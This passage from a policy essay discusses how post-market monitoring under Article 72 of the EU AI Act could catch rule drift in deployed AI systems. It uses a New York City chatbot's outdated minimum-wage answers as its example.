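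The division of labour may be a bigger weakness. Article 72 puts the main duty on the provider, but the deployer often learns of a rule change first. A company that sells the same eligibility software to 300 town councils can't follow every local by-law, while a council knows when it has changed its own. Article 72 doesn't spell out a solution, but the provider could use the instructions that deployers have to follow to make each council rerun its test questions whenever a rule changes and report the failures.

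The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody can show how much drift they catch. The New York case suggests that much will depend on what the plans contain. A plan to report a monthly accuracy figure for MyCity might well have satisfied a regulator, but it could easily have missed the new minimum wage. If the plan had listed upcoming rule changes and assigned someone to ask the chatbot about each one on the day it took effect, the city would have found the error on 1 January 2024.
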